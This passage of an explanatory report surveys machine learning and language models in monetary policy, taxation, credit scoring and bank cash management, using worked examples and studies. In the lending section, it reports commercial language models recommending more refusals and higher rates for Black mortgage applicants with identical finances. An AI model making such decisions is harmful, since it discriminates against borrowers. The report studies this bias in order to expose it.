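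reward = −[(inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in rate)²]

With inflation at 4 percent, unemployment at 5.5 percent and a half-point rise, the reward is −(4 + 0.5 + 0.025) = −4.525. A perfect quarter scores zero. (The weights are the researchers' choice, and different weights would produce a different policy.)

The learning method, called Q-learning, sorts economic conditions into 1,512 cells. For each cell and each of the three actions, it stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later quarters counting slightly less. After every simulated quarter, it corrects the estimate it has just used:

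new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate in the next cell − old estimate)

If the old estimate was −100 and the best estimate in the next cell is −90, the part in brackets comes to −4.525 − 89.1 + 100 = 6.375, and the new estimate is about −99.4. Over many such corrections, the estimate for raising the rate comes to include the benefit of lower inflation a year later. One time in ten, the system picks an action at random, so that it keeps trying actions it currently rates as poor. After thousands of simulated quarters, the finished policy is a table that lists the best-rated action for each cell.

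This simple method, Q-learning, scored better than the more elaborate ones. It averaged −615 over simulated runs of up to twenty years, compared with −681 for a deep neural network and −683 for the Taylor rule. But results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 310 for Q-learning and 502 for the Taylor rule. Wang and colleagues used 100 to 200 runs per method. If those runs were independent, the gap of 68 between Q-learning and the Taylor rule is only 1.1 to 1.6 times its standard error, which is too small to rule out chance. Q-learning was also the best of several methods, and the top scorer in such a comparison has usually had some luck. The researchers themselves call the difference between the top two methods negligible.

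Another result casts doubt on the simulated economy itself. A policy of never changing the rate scored −715, only 5 percent worse than the Taylor rule, which suggests that interest rates have little effect in the fitted equations. This problem is common in regressions on historical data. The Fed tends to raise rates when it expects inflation to rise, so high rates often come shortly before high inflation, and raising rates looks useless or even harmful in the regression. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a difference in training that helps explain why such problems are missed. Econometricians focus mostly on whether the data can reveal the true effect of an action, while reinforcement-learning researchers usually take the simulator as given and look for the best policy in it.

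Rawat also warns that these algorithms can settle on an inferior policy with no visible sign of it, and that an exact solution, where feasible, generally matches or beats them. Wang and colleagues simulated a linear economy with a quadratic loss. If the restriction to half-point steps is set aside, a standard engineering method can calculate the best rule for such an economy directly. Including that rule in the comparison would have shown how far each method was from the best achievable score.

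Even a clear win would have been limited evidence, because the researchers trained and tested every method in the same fitted economy. Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer partly addressed this problem in a 2021 paper, *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained interest-rate rules in an economy estimated from US data for 1987 to 2007. In that economy, their rules kept inflation and output closer to target than either standard policy rules or the rates the Fed had set. They then tested the rules in DSGE models not used in training. A rule that does well in several models with different assumptions is less likely to have exploited a quirk of one of them. The comparison with the Fed is weaker evidence, because it is subject to the Lucas critique.

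### Imitating the committee

Language models offer a way around the shortage of training data, since they already contain a good deal of economics and a detailed record of what the Fed has done. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), the largest test so far, is a successor to the simulated committees described earlier. It gives twelve language-model agents the biographies and known policy leanings of the real voting members, along with the economic data available before each meeting. Each agent gives a preferred rate and a confidence level. The agents then discuss the economy, state their preferred rates again and vote on a proposal from the simulated chair. If a majority dissents, the median preferred rate takes effect instead.

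Over 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026, the simulated committee's rate differed from the Fed's by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Fed leaves its rate unchanged at most meetings, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have been off by an average of only 12.6 basis points. At the 74 meetings when the Fed changed its rate, the simulation's average error was 12.8 basis points, compared with 37 for the no-change forecast.

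These figures come from what Kazinnik and Sinclair call a conditional backtest. Before each meeting, they reset the simulation to the actual interest rate and supplied the Fed's actual previous statement, so a mistake at one meeting could not carry over to the next. An algorithm in charge of the rate would not be reset this way. During the inflation of 2022 and 2023, the simulated rate was too low by an average of 15.8 basis points over 13 meetings, because the agents kept choosing half-point rises when the Fed was making three-quarter-point ones. If those misses had added up, the simulated rate would have ended about two percentage points below the real one. Agents that saw their own rate falling behind might have caught up, but a conditional test can't show whether they would.

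An unconditional test lets the simulation continue from its own earlier decisions. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, noted in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that accuracy was "much lower" in this test, but his slides, which discuss an earlier version of the work, give no figure. That version also reported that the agents' discussion produced an error 29 percent smaller than a mechanical voting formula did. In the July 2026 version, the formula did slightly better than the discussion, with an average error of 7.5 basis points. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the agents' initial opinions, which they form after reading the Fed's latest rate and statement.

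Look-ahead bias is a concern because the underlying model, GPT-4o, could reproduce the Fed's decision from its training data for 97 percent of the meetings. But the simulation's average error was about the same for meetings before the training data ended (8.2 basis points) as for the 22 meetings after (9.1). It also missed the emergency cut of March 2020 by 65.5 basis points, even though GPT-4o could reproduce that decision correctly. Forecasts made before the meetings have had mixed results. The original forecasts were for a small cut in April 2026 and a small rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version gets both right, but only in hindsight. For September, Kazinnik and Sinclair listed 3.75 percent in a paper dated 12 July, and the midpoint of the Fed's range after its September rise was 3.875 percent.

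Like FedSight AI's score, these figures count any disagreement with the Fed as an error, even where the Fed was wrong. In January 2022, with US inflation at about 7 percent, the simulated committee produced a rate of 0.42 percent, while the Fed kept its rate near zero until March. The backtest lists this as one of the simulation's twelve largest misses, although many economists now think the Fed should have started raising rates earlier. In 2021, the simulation got a perfect score for direction by staying near zero along with the Fed while inflation climbed.

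An unconditional test would not fix this either. The economic data reflect the rates the Fed actually set, so if the simulated committee chose 1 percent where the Fed had chosen 3, the next inflation figure it received would be the same. To judge a policy, researchers need an economy that reacts to it.

The backtest does make the simulated committee useful for experiments on how such a system behaves. Kazinnik and Sinclair created a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, and replaced four of the twelve members. With four historical hawks, who tend to favor higher rates, the rate ended 2026 at 4.06 percent. With four doves, it ended at 2.38 percent on identical data. The descriptions of the agents' characters seem to have influenced the rate more than the committee's legal mandate did. When the agents were told to care only about inflation during the surge of 2021 and 2022,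 the rate rose by only about 6 basis points per meeting. The two effects are not directly comparable, because the first built up over four meetings and the second is an average for single meetings, but at the first meeting alone the new hawks and doves differed by 37 basis points.

The agents also responded to political pressure. Kazinnik and Sinclair told them that the president was publicly demanding a cut of one percentage point. This contained no new information about the economy, but the rate came out about 10 basis points lower. A public demand for a rise of the same size raised it by about as much. When only the chair was under pressure, the other agents voted down the chair's proposal and the outcome hardly changed, a protection that a model deciding alone would not have.

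### Language models in simulated economies

*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, from October 2026, describes a planned experiment in which the economy reacts to policy. It would put a small language model inside six economic simulators, most of them DSGE models. At each of four turns, the language model receives the state of the economy and a signal of how economic news has changed, then picks a policy lever and how far to move it. The simulator then calculates the next quarter and returns a score.

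The researchers have yet to run most of this experiment. They want to compare two ways of training the language model, PPO and GRPO. PPO estimates the value of each step, while GRPO compares only the final totals of several runs that started from the same point. They expect PPO to cope better with policies that take several quarters to work. They also plan to test whether a policy learned in one simulator works in another, and how it responds to pandemic scenarios and past surprises in European monetary policy. The results tables for the trained policies still contain placeholders, so there is no evidence yet that a language model can learn good policy this way.

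The researchers have completed two smaller pieces of work, neither of which involved a language model. They ran ten checks on two of the simulators to make sure that shocks passed through the equations properly. They also scored five policy moves that they had picked by hand, and four of the five did worse than no action:

| Scenario and move | Size of move | Loss with no action | Loss with the move |
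|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, cut | 0.05 | 216 | 219 |
| Recession, cut | 0.50 | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation, rise (more weight on inflation) | 0.05 | 334 | 333 |
| Stagflation, rise | 0.50 | 369 | 378 |
| Cost-push inflation, rise | 0.25 | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Cutting rates in a recession is standard policy, so the scoring is more likely to be wrong than the economics. The test covered only a short period, and a move can do harm before it does good. A system trained on such scores would learn to do nothing. The researchers plan to try longer horizons of up to twelve quarters. That may solve the problem, but it also makes it harder to tell which of several moves produced the result.

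### Taxes

The AI Economist, a project that Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020, applied reinforcement learning to income tax. Its simulated workers, who differ in skill, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A simulated government sets the tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn how best to balance earnings against effort under the current taxes, while the government learns which taxes give the best combination of equality and output.

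In this small world, the learned tax schedule achieved a 16 percent better trade-off between equality and productivity than a schedule based on a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which reduced their average rate. The government could learn to allow for this because it was learning at the same time as the workers. But the world had no banks, employers or inflation, so the 16 percent does not estimate what any real country could gain.

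Alexander Trott and colleagues adapted the AI Economist to pandemic policy in 2021. In their simulation, which they fitted to US COVID-19 data, state governments choose how strict their restrictions are and the federal government chooses how much to pay in subsidies. The learned policies scored better than the states' actual decisions on a combined measure of health and economic results, and still did so when the assumed infection rates were moderately wrong. But the researchers could fit the simulation only after they had pandemic data. A government in March 2020 would have had to guess how restrictions affected infections and jobs, the relationships that mattered most.

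Mi and colleagues, who cite both projects as forerunners, went further in fitting the simulated population to real people. They trained simulated households to copy the changes in spending and working hours recorded in US consumer surveys from 2014 to 2018, then linked them to a simulated economy with firms, a bank and a government. In one experiment, a language model set taxes from 2015 onwards, aiming to raise GDP. It decided directly in one version, and in the other it ran several proposed policies through the simulator and picked one based on the results. An epidemic struck the simulated economy in 2020, cutting working hours to 88 percent of what households had planned and lowering productivity for a year.

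When the simulation included the epidemic, GDP in 2025 was 10.29 percent higher if the language model could try out its policies first. Without the epidemic, GDP was still 8.89 percent higher, so most of the advantage did not come from handling a crisis. Trying out policies first only slightly reduced the fall in GDP in 2020, from 11.65 percent to 10.36 percent.

The gain came from longer working hours. The language model that rehearsed its policies generally chose lower and less progressive taxes, and by 2025 the simulated households were working 15.28 percent more hours than when the model decided directly. In a standard production function in which labor accounts for about two thirds of output, that alone raises GDP by 1.1528^0.67 − 1, or about 10 percent. The whole result depends on how strongly households respond to taxes, which is a weak part of the simulator. When Mi and colleagues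 tested it on survey data from 2020 to 2024, its errors in predicting changes in a household's working hours were only about 6 percent smaller than if it had assumed the average change for every household.

The language model appears to have rehearsed on the same simulator that produced the final GDP figures. If that simulator exaggerates the effect of tax cuts on work, the language model will choose tax cuts and the simulator's GDP figures will make those cuts look successful. The comparison shows that a language model makes better use of a simulator when it can query it. This result is useful for an advisory tool, but it does not show that the chosen taxes would raise GDP in the United States.

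When Mi and colleagues changed the language model's goal from higher GDP to higher social welfare, it reversed its policy and set higher, more progressive taxes. Simulated welfare in the final year was 34.4 percent higher than under direct decisions, and GDP was 11.11 percent lower. Someone has to choose between those two goals before the system starts, and the simulator can't help them make that choice.

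### How simulated people respond to the algorithm

These projects differ in how they represent people's adjustment to the algorithm:

| Work | The simulated economy | How people respond to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear equations fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025 | According to the same fixed coefficients, whoever sets the rate |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | None, as the data come from history | They do not respond |
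| *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* | Six existing models, most with forward-looking households and firms | They look ahead, but do not learn how the language model behaves |
| Mi and colleagues | Households based on surveys, competitive firms, a bank and a government | According to habits learned from 2014 to 2018 |
| The AI Economist | An invented world of workers who gather, trade and build | They keep learning as the taxes change |

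The language-model experiment misses part of this adjustment, even though DSGE models include expectations. Each action enters the simulator as a shock, a temporary departure from how policy normally works in the model's equations. The simulated households react to the move and to its gradual fading, but they don't expect another one. Real bond traders would study the system's past decisions and trade ahead of the next, as they did before the Fed's rate rise in September 2026. To represent that, the researchers would have to build the language model's behavior into what households and firms expect, and solve the DSGE model again each time training changed that behavior.

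The workers in the AI Economist do adapt in this way, but their economy is the least realistic of the five. Mi and colleagues simulate the most realistic households, whose habits stay fixed however much the tax system changes. A tax cut far outside anything that happened between 2014 and 2018 is therefore out of distribution for both the simulated households and the language model that proposes it.

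## Lending decisions made by models

The evidence on automated lending comes largely from real borrowers. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, make millions of decisions a year, and often know within a year or two which loans went bad. An underwriting model, which predicts whether a borrower will repay, can therefore learn from far more decisions than a model that sets a central bank's interest rate. However, most of those decisions date from ordinary years, not the unusual ones when lending does the most damage to an economy.

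### From application to offer

Someone who applies for a personal loan reports an income, a job and existing debts, and a credit bureau supplies a record of past payments. The traditional model, a logistic regression, multiplies each item by a weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with a total of −2.44 has a predicted default rate of 8 percent. If a missed payment in the past year adds 0.8, the same applicant with one missed payment has a total of −1.64 and a predicted rate of about 16 percent. The lender finds the weights, such as this 0.8, by fitting the formula to old loans. Machine-learning models replace the simple sum with something more flexible, such as a set of decision trees, so a missed payment can count for more when the applicant has a short credit history.

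The lender then needs a cut-off. Suppose it earns 8 on each loan of 100 that the borrower repays and loses 60 on each default. If p is the default rate, the expected profit per loan is:

8 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 8 − 68p

The lender breaks even when the default rate p is 8/68, or about 11.8 percent. It should earn an average of 2.56 per loan to a group with a predicted default rate of 8 percent, but if the true rate is 16 percent, it loses an average of 2.88 per loan.

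A lender can take on riskier borrowers by charging more. At a default rate of 16 percent, the lender would break even by earning 11.43 on each repaid loan. But a higher price drives away the safest applicants, who can borrow elsewhere, and makes repayment harder for those who stay, so the default rate can rise with the price. Credit card lenders also set a limit. Borrowers in trouble tend to use up their remaining credit before they default, so a high limit increases the loss on those accounts.

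A lender can lose money even if its model ranks applicants perfectly by risk. If a recession doubles everyone's default rate, the ranking stays the same, but applicants with a predicted default rate of 8 percent now default at a rate of 16 percent. A lender whose cut-off was a predicted 11.8 percent would have to lower it to 5.9 percent to avoid losses, and it may not learn this from its own loans until months later, when borrowers have missed several payments.

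### No repayment record for refused applicants

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 400 self-employed people with low reported incomes apply to a bank for loans. Loan officers talk to all of them and approve the 100 who have plenty of work lined up, but nobody records that work in the database. Of the 100 approved, 6 percent default, whereas 20 percent of the other 300 would have defaulted.

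A model trained on the bank's records predicts a 6 percent default rate for everyone with this profile, which implies a profit of 3.92 per loan. If the bank replaces its officers with the model and approves all 400 applicants, the default rate is 16.5 percent and the bank loses 3.22 per loan. A backtest would not reveal the problem, because it uses the same 100 loans.

The opposite mistake, refusing people who would have repaid, is even harder to detect. If the bank has always refused a group, its records contain no evidence of these exclusion errors, and a model trained on those records will probably keep refusing the group. The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. If their true default rate is 16 percent, a thousand such loans of 100 each cost the bank 2,880. Credit bureau records are a cheaper check, but they show repayment only for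 refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere.

### How separate decisions become a lever

A lender that tightens its cut-off in a downturn protects itself, but when most lenders do so together, firms can't renew their loans, households spend less, and people who would have repaid lose the income to do it. Suppose a downturn raises the default rate by 2 percentage points, and each point of increase leads lenders to cut credit enough to add another half point. The default rate then rises by 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 points in total, twice the original shock. Economists call lending procyclical when it amplifies the economy's swings.

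Human loan officers also tighten credit in recessions, but models could make the tightening faster and more uniform, because lenders with similar data and methods would reach the same conclusion at about the same time. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) warned of such herding if many banks buy the same supplier's model. Smaller UK banks were then turning more to outside suppliers.

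A regulatory change in China shows part of the feedback between credit supply and defaults. On 17 November 2017 the central bank published draft rules that cut off much of the funding for shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system). Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* that growth in total credit fell by 4 percentage points in less than a year. Many sole proprietors defaulted because they could no longer roll over their loans. At the online lender whose records the study used, the default rate rose by 3 points by the end of December, and the lender raised its minimum score for a loan in response.

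Another argument is that models could make lending less procyclical. Banks usually lend against collateral, mainly property. When house prices fall, firms can borrow less, which weakens the economy and pushes prices down further. A lender that relies on sales and payment data needs no collateral. *Data, Collateral, and Implications for the Credit Cycle* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 2 million Chinese firms that had borrowed from both banks and the technology company Ant Group, and concluded that such lending could weaken this loop. According to the 2019 work, a 10 percent change in house prices was associated with a change of about 9 percent in banks' collateralised lending and 5 percent in their lending to small firms. For MYbank, an online bank linked to Ant, the estimate was 2.4 percent and not statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates are only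 loosely comparable because the bank figures cover 2005 to 2013 and the MYbank figure covers 2011 to 2017. But a firm's sales also fall in a recession, and a model that tracks them daily could cut the firm's credit sooner than a bank that revalues the firm's property once a year.

### Two shocks in China

The 2017 rules also let Gambacorta and colleagues test how well models predict under stress. Their data cover 343,976 personal loans that the online lender made between May and September 2017, with repayments up to October 2018. They compared three ways of ranking borrowers by risk. One was the lender's machine-learning score, which used 20 variables chosen from about 300. The other two were logistic regressions, one using only credit card and bank data and the other adding data from phones and online shopping.

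Each model was measured by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender's score did best at 0.639, which means it still got more than a third of such pairs wrong. The regression with all the data reached 0.607, and the regression on bank data reached 0.594.

All three models did worse after the rules changed, but the machine-learning score still beat both regressions, and its lead over the regression that used the same variables grew. The regressions also became too optimistic. They gave slightly lower risk estimates to borrowers who defaulted in the two months after the new rules than to those who defaulted just before, while the machine-learning score showed no significant change. The shifts were less than one percentage point, on typical estimates of about 25 percent.

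Gambacorta and colleagues fitted the regressions to the same loans they tested them on, which gave the regressions an advantage in the comparison. But the lender had trained its score on more data, and its staff may have used their own experience to choose variables and weights, so the score's lead can't be credited to machine learning alone. The data also include only approved applicants.

More importantly, the lender made all of these loans before the shock. The result shows that its score still ranked existing borrowers fairly well, but not that the model would have approved the right people during the crisis. The company itself decided to raise the minimum score. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about machine learning from 1.8 million loans that a Chinese online bank made to small firms. One co-author worked at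 Ant Group's research institute.

COVID-19 was a harsher test. Bao and Huang (2021), in *Shadow Banking in a Crisis*, compared loans from three leading Chinese fintech lenders with loans from one state-owned bank between July 2019 and June 2020. Before the pandemic, 2 to 5 percent of borrowers at both types of lender were delinquent, meaning they had broken their repayment terms. Five months after the outbreak, the rate was still 4 percent at the bank but above 20 percent at the fintech lenders. If more than 20 percent of its borrowers defaulted, the lender in the example above would lose at least 5.60 per loan, though many late payers catch up.

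Part of the increase arose because, after the outbreak, the fintech lenders lent more to new customers, people on low incomes and residents of badly infected cities, while the bank's extra credit went mostly to existing customers. But first-time borrowers and local infection rates did not fully explain the gap. People with loans from both the bank and a fintech lender paid the bank first, which no model of their finances would predict unless its designers had already seen a crisis.

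Bao and Huang also found that before the outbreak, borrowers with higher interest rates were more likely to fall behind on payments, as expected if lenders price risk correctly. Afterwards this relationship disappeared for fintech loans, so their interest rates no longer reflected the risk. This is worse than a general rise in defaults, which lenders could handle with a stricter cut-off. However, the evidence compares types of lender rather than types of model, since banks use statistical models too, and a single state-owned bank may not be typical.

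About 35 percent of banks surveyed by the Bank of England in August 2020 said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey, which Bholat and colleagues describe in *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?*, covered 26 banks with about 88 percent of UK bank assets, so the figure represents roughly nine banks. They reported only whether the effect was small or large, and their answers covered models for fraud and customer service as well as credit. Bholat and colleagues thought the likely causes were rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays, which forced banks to recalibrate traditional models too.

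### When payment holidays hid the missed payments

In the United States, payment holidays corrupted the main input to underwriting models. Under the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, a lender that let a borrower pause payments generally had to report the loan to the credit bureaus as "current". Cherry (2021) counted more than 70 million people who obtained such relief, many of whom kept paying in full. The credit record therefore did not show whether a borrower with a paused loan was broke or just cautious. In the logistic formula above, hiding one missed payment lowers the estimated risk from 16 percent to 8 percent, so the lender approves a loan on which it should expect to lose money.

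Credit scores rose during the deepest recession in decades. Homeowners who paused their mortgages gained an average of 14 points, compared with 7 for those who did not, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). The median score of people who had been behind on their student loans in 2019 rose much more, from 501 to 575 in a year, because the government had marked their overdue loans as current, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025).

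Lenders did not fully trust these scores. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores, the share of applicants who obtained new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low. Banks also reported stricter standards. This caution protected lenders from the inflated scores, but a downturn deepens when lenders tighten credit together. A model with a fixed cut-off and nobody to override it would have lent more as unemployment rose, which might have helped the economy at the lenders' expense.

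The distortion lasted for years. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies*, examined why the delinquency rate on car loans to subprime borrowers, those with scores below 620, had reached its highest level since 2000. They recalculated the rates for the third quarter of 2023 as if everyone still had their score from the end of 2019:

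| Credit score group | Delinquency rate, actual scores | Delinquency rate, 2019 scores | Share of car loan balances, actual scores | Share of car loan balances, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 15.2% | 10.4% | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Near prime | 2.6% | 2.5% | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Prime | 0.3% | 0.4% | 54.6% | 44.4% |
| All | 3.5% | 3.5% | 100% | 100% |

Many people had moved out of the subprime group, and those who remained were a worse risk on average. A lender that still expected subprime borrowers to have the 12 percent delinquency rate of late 2019 would have charged them too little, even though the scoring formula had not changed.

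Delinquency rates on car loans in the higher score groups hardly differ whether borrowers are grouped by their actual scores or their 2019 scores, so the people who moved up were not obviously riskier than their new scores implied. Credit cards give more cause for concern, because the near-prime delinquency rate was 5.3 percent with actual scores and 4.4 percent with 2019 scores. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency*, an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, followed people whose scores had recently risen above 600. Before the pandemic, their card delinquencies moved much like everyone else's. Those whose scores rose during the pandemic later fell behind noticeably more often than the general population.

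In *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025) link the rise in delinquencies not only to inflated scores but also to looser lending standards, heavier card borrowing and monthly car payments that grew by nearly 30 percent between 2020 and 2023. They say later tightening by banks helped stabilise card delinquencies by the third quarter of 2025.

Missed student loan payments began to reappear on credit reports in early 2025, and Liberty Street Economics projected that more than nine million borrowers would see large drops in their credit scores. In earlier years, a new student loan delinquency had lowered scores by an average of 87 points for borrowers with scores below 620 and 171 points for those with scores of 760 or more. Many of the borrowers affected in 2025 had already been behind for months, so the sudden fall in their scores reflected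 a change in reporting rules more than a change in their finances. An automated lender that cut credit limits whenever scores fell would have reacted as if millions of people had fallen into financial trouble within a few weeks.

### Who gains access in ordinary times

Lenders that use more data can approve people whom a traditional score would exclude. Gambacorta and colleagues describe earlier work by Julapa Jagtiani and Catharine Lemieux on LendingClub, a US online lender. The correlation between LendingClub's risk grades and traditional FICO scores fell from about 80 percent for loans made in 2007 to about 35 percent for loans made in 2014 and 2015, as the company relied more on other data. Some borrowers with subprime scores received better grades and cheaper loans, and the grades predicted repayment well over the next two years. But the economy was growing in those years, and the Chinese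 fintech lenders' delinquency rates also looked fine until January 2020.

Lending models can widen access to credit without reducing disparities between groups. Andreas Fuster and colleagues used data on US mortgages to compare a traditional logistic model with a random forest, neither of which used race as an input. The random forest predicted a lower default risk than the logistic model for about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers and about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated lending market, the random forest slightly narrowed the gap in approvals between groups but widened the gap in interest rates. A more flexible model separates good risks from bad ones more sharply, and in this market more of the borrowers it moved into the cheaper category were white or Asian.

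Lending models can be compared with the people who often made these decisions before them, as well as with other models. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues (2019) studied US mortgages that government-backed companies guarantee against default. The guarantee fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, so credit risk doesn't justify lenders charging different rates within the same category. Even so, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on loans to buy a home. Online lenders that used algorithms also charged these groups more, but the gap was about 40 percent smaller than at face-to-face lenders. Replacing people with algorithms seems to have reduced this form of discrimination without ending it, perhaps because lenders can still use software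 to charge more to customers who are less likely to shop around.

### Language-model agents in lending

Most fully automated loan decisions come from predictors, not language models. Upstart, a US lending platform, reported that it handled 91 percent of its loans in 2024 with no human involvement, within its partner banks' credit policies. Lenders have used language-model agents mainly for customer service and paperwork. The online mortgage lender Better introduced a voice assistant called Betsy in late 2024 to answer borrowers' questions and collect application details. In 2025, software companies were selling agents that read payslips and bank statements, ask for missing documents and draft credit memos for a banker to sign. In these arrangements, a separate model or an employee still approves or refuses the loan.

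An agent without the authority to approve loans can still determine whether one is approved. If it overlooks a missed payment on a bank statement, the underwriting model receives a total of −2.44 instead of −1.64, predicts an 8 percent chance of default and approves the loan. The cut-off has worked as intended, and an employee who checks only the memo will not find the error.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues took real US mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked commercial language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances, and the gap was widest for those with low credit scores. Telling the models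 to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

The models in that experiment are now old, and a real lender would not normally include race in the prompt, although names and addresses can reveal it. The ease of the repair is also a concern, because one added sentence changed which applicants a language model approved. A logistic regression keeps the same weights until someone refits it. A lender that edits its language model's instructions, or whose supplier updates the model, would have to test the system again before relying on its earlier repayment record.

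## Cash and emergency lending in a financial panic

A lender usually discovers that its underwriting model is bad over months, as borrowers fall behind, but a bank that runs short of cash can fail within a day, even if all its borrowers are still paying. In March 2023, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. The main argument for automating cash management in a panic is that people have very little time to do it.

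### How a solvent bank runs short

Suppose a bank owes 100 to other financial firms, which can demand repayment at any time. It has 10 in cash, plus bonds that will pay 95 when they mature, so at maturity its assets would exceed its debts by 5. If lenders ask for 10, the cash covers it. To repay more than that, the bank has to sell bonds early, and buyers who know it is in a hurry pay only 85 percent of the bonds' value at maturity.

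To repay 20, the bank sells bonds worth 11.8 at maturity, and its cushion shrinks to 3.2. If lenders ask for 30, the cushion shrinks to 1.5, and if they ask for about 38, it is gone. Each lender that leaves weakens the bank, which gives the remaining lenders more reason to leave.

A central bank can stop this by lending against the bonds. If lenders ask for 40, the bank uses its cash and borrows the other 30. It still owns bonds that will pay 95, and it owes 60 to its remaining lenders and 30 to the central bank, so the cushion is still 5 before interest. But this works only if the bonds really will pay 95. (Silicon Valley Bank had large losses on its bonds, so it was not a clear case of a solvent bank short of cash.)

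### Payments between banks

Banks also need cash on ordinary days, to pay each other. Large payments go through real-time gross settlement systems, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in the United Kingdom, which settle each payment individually and immediately in central bank money. A bank can borrow that money for the day against collateral, which then can't earn a return elsewhere, or it can wait for incoming payments and use them to fund its own.

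A bank can borrow less by waiting for incoming payments before making its own, but this can hold up payments across the system. Suppose bank A owes 10 to B, B owes 10 to C, and C owes 10 to A. If any one of them starts with 10, the same money can settle all three payments. If each waits to be paid first, no payments are made, which is known as gridlock. A bank's cash manager therefore has to decide how much to borrow in the morning and how quickly to release payments during the day.

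### A language model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave these decisions to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had no special training. They told it to act as a bank's cash manager, described a situation in a few sentences and asked what it would do. They ran each of three main prompts ten times.

In the first scenario, the bank had $10 and two payments of $1 waiting, and an urgent payment of $10 might arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It gave the same answer when Aldasoro and Desai multiplied the amounts up to a billion or replaced "urgent" with words such as "important".

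o3 was also extremely cautious. Even when the urgent payment had only a 0.1 percent chance of arriving, o3 held back the small payments in seven of ten runs. Waiting is certain to delay $2, while paying now has a one-in-a-thousand chance of delaying $10. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment costs at least 200 times as much as delaying a dollar of the others. The prompt didn't specify these costs, so the answer isn't strictly wrong, but a bank that behaved this way would rarely pay anyone early.

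The second prompt added an expected inflow. The bank had $10, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90 percent chance of receiving $2 and a 50 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In nine runs o3 sent the $1 payment and held the $2 one. Aldasoro and Desai call this not fully optimal. Whichever payment it sent, the bank could cover the urgent one only if the inflow arrived, so sending the $2 was just as safe and would have settled twice as much.

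In the third, the model had to choose how much to borrow at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5 percent. A $5 payment was due in the first period, and delaying it would cost 1 percent. There was a 90 percent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second period, which would cost 1.5 percent to delay. The bank had a 99 percent chance of receiving $5 in each period and would have to cover any final shortfall with a more expensive loan. o3 borrowed $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two.

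That was a sensible amount, but part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. In the summary of o3's reasoning, the risk of needing the expensive loan was 0.00045, based on both inflows failing. But the bank would be short of cash if either one failed and the urgent payment arrived, which has a probability of (1 − 0.99²) × 0.9, or about 1.8 percent. Even at that probability, the expected cost of a shortfall is only about half a cent, while borrowing another $5 would cost 7.5 cents, so the error didn't change the answer here, though it could have if the odds had been less favorable.

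Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, answer similar questions in an online form. Some described suspicious orders, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help with these.

These experiments did not test a panic, because there was only one agent, it considered only its own bank's costs, and the prompts supplied most of the probabilities. In a real payment system, the 99 percent chance of an inflow depends on what other cash managers do. If they all used agents as cautious as the one in the first experiment, many of those inflows would not arrive on time. If the chance of each inflow fell to 50 percent, the risk of a shortfall in the third experiment would rise from 1.8 percent to 67.5 percent.

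### Stay or run

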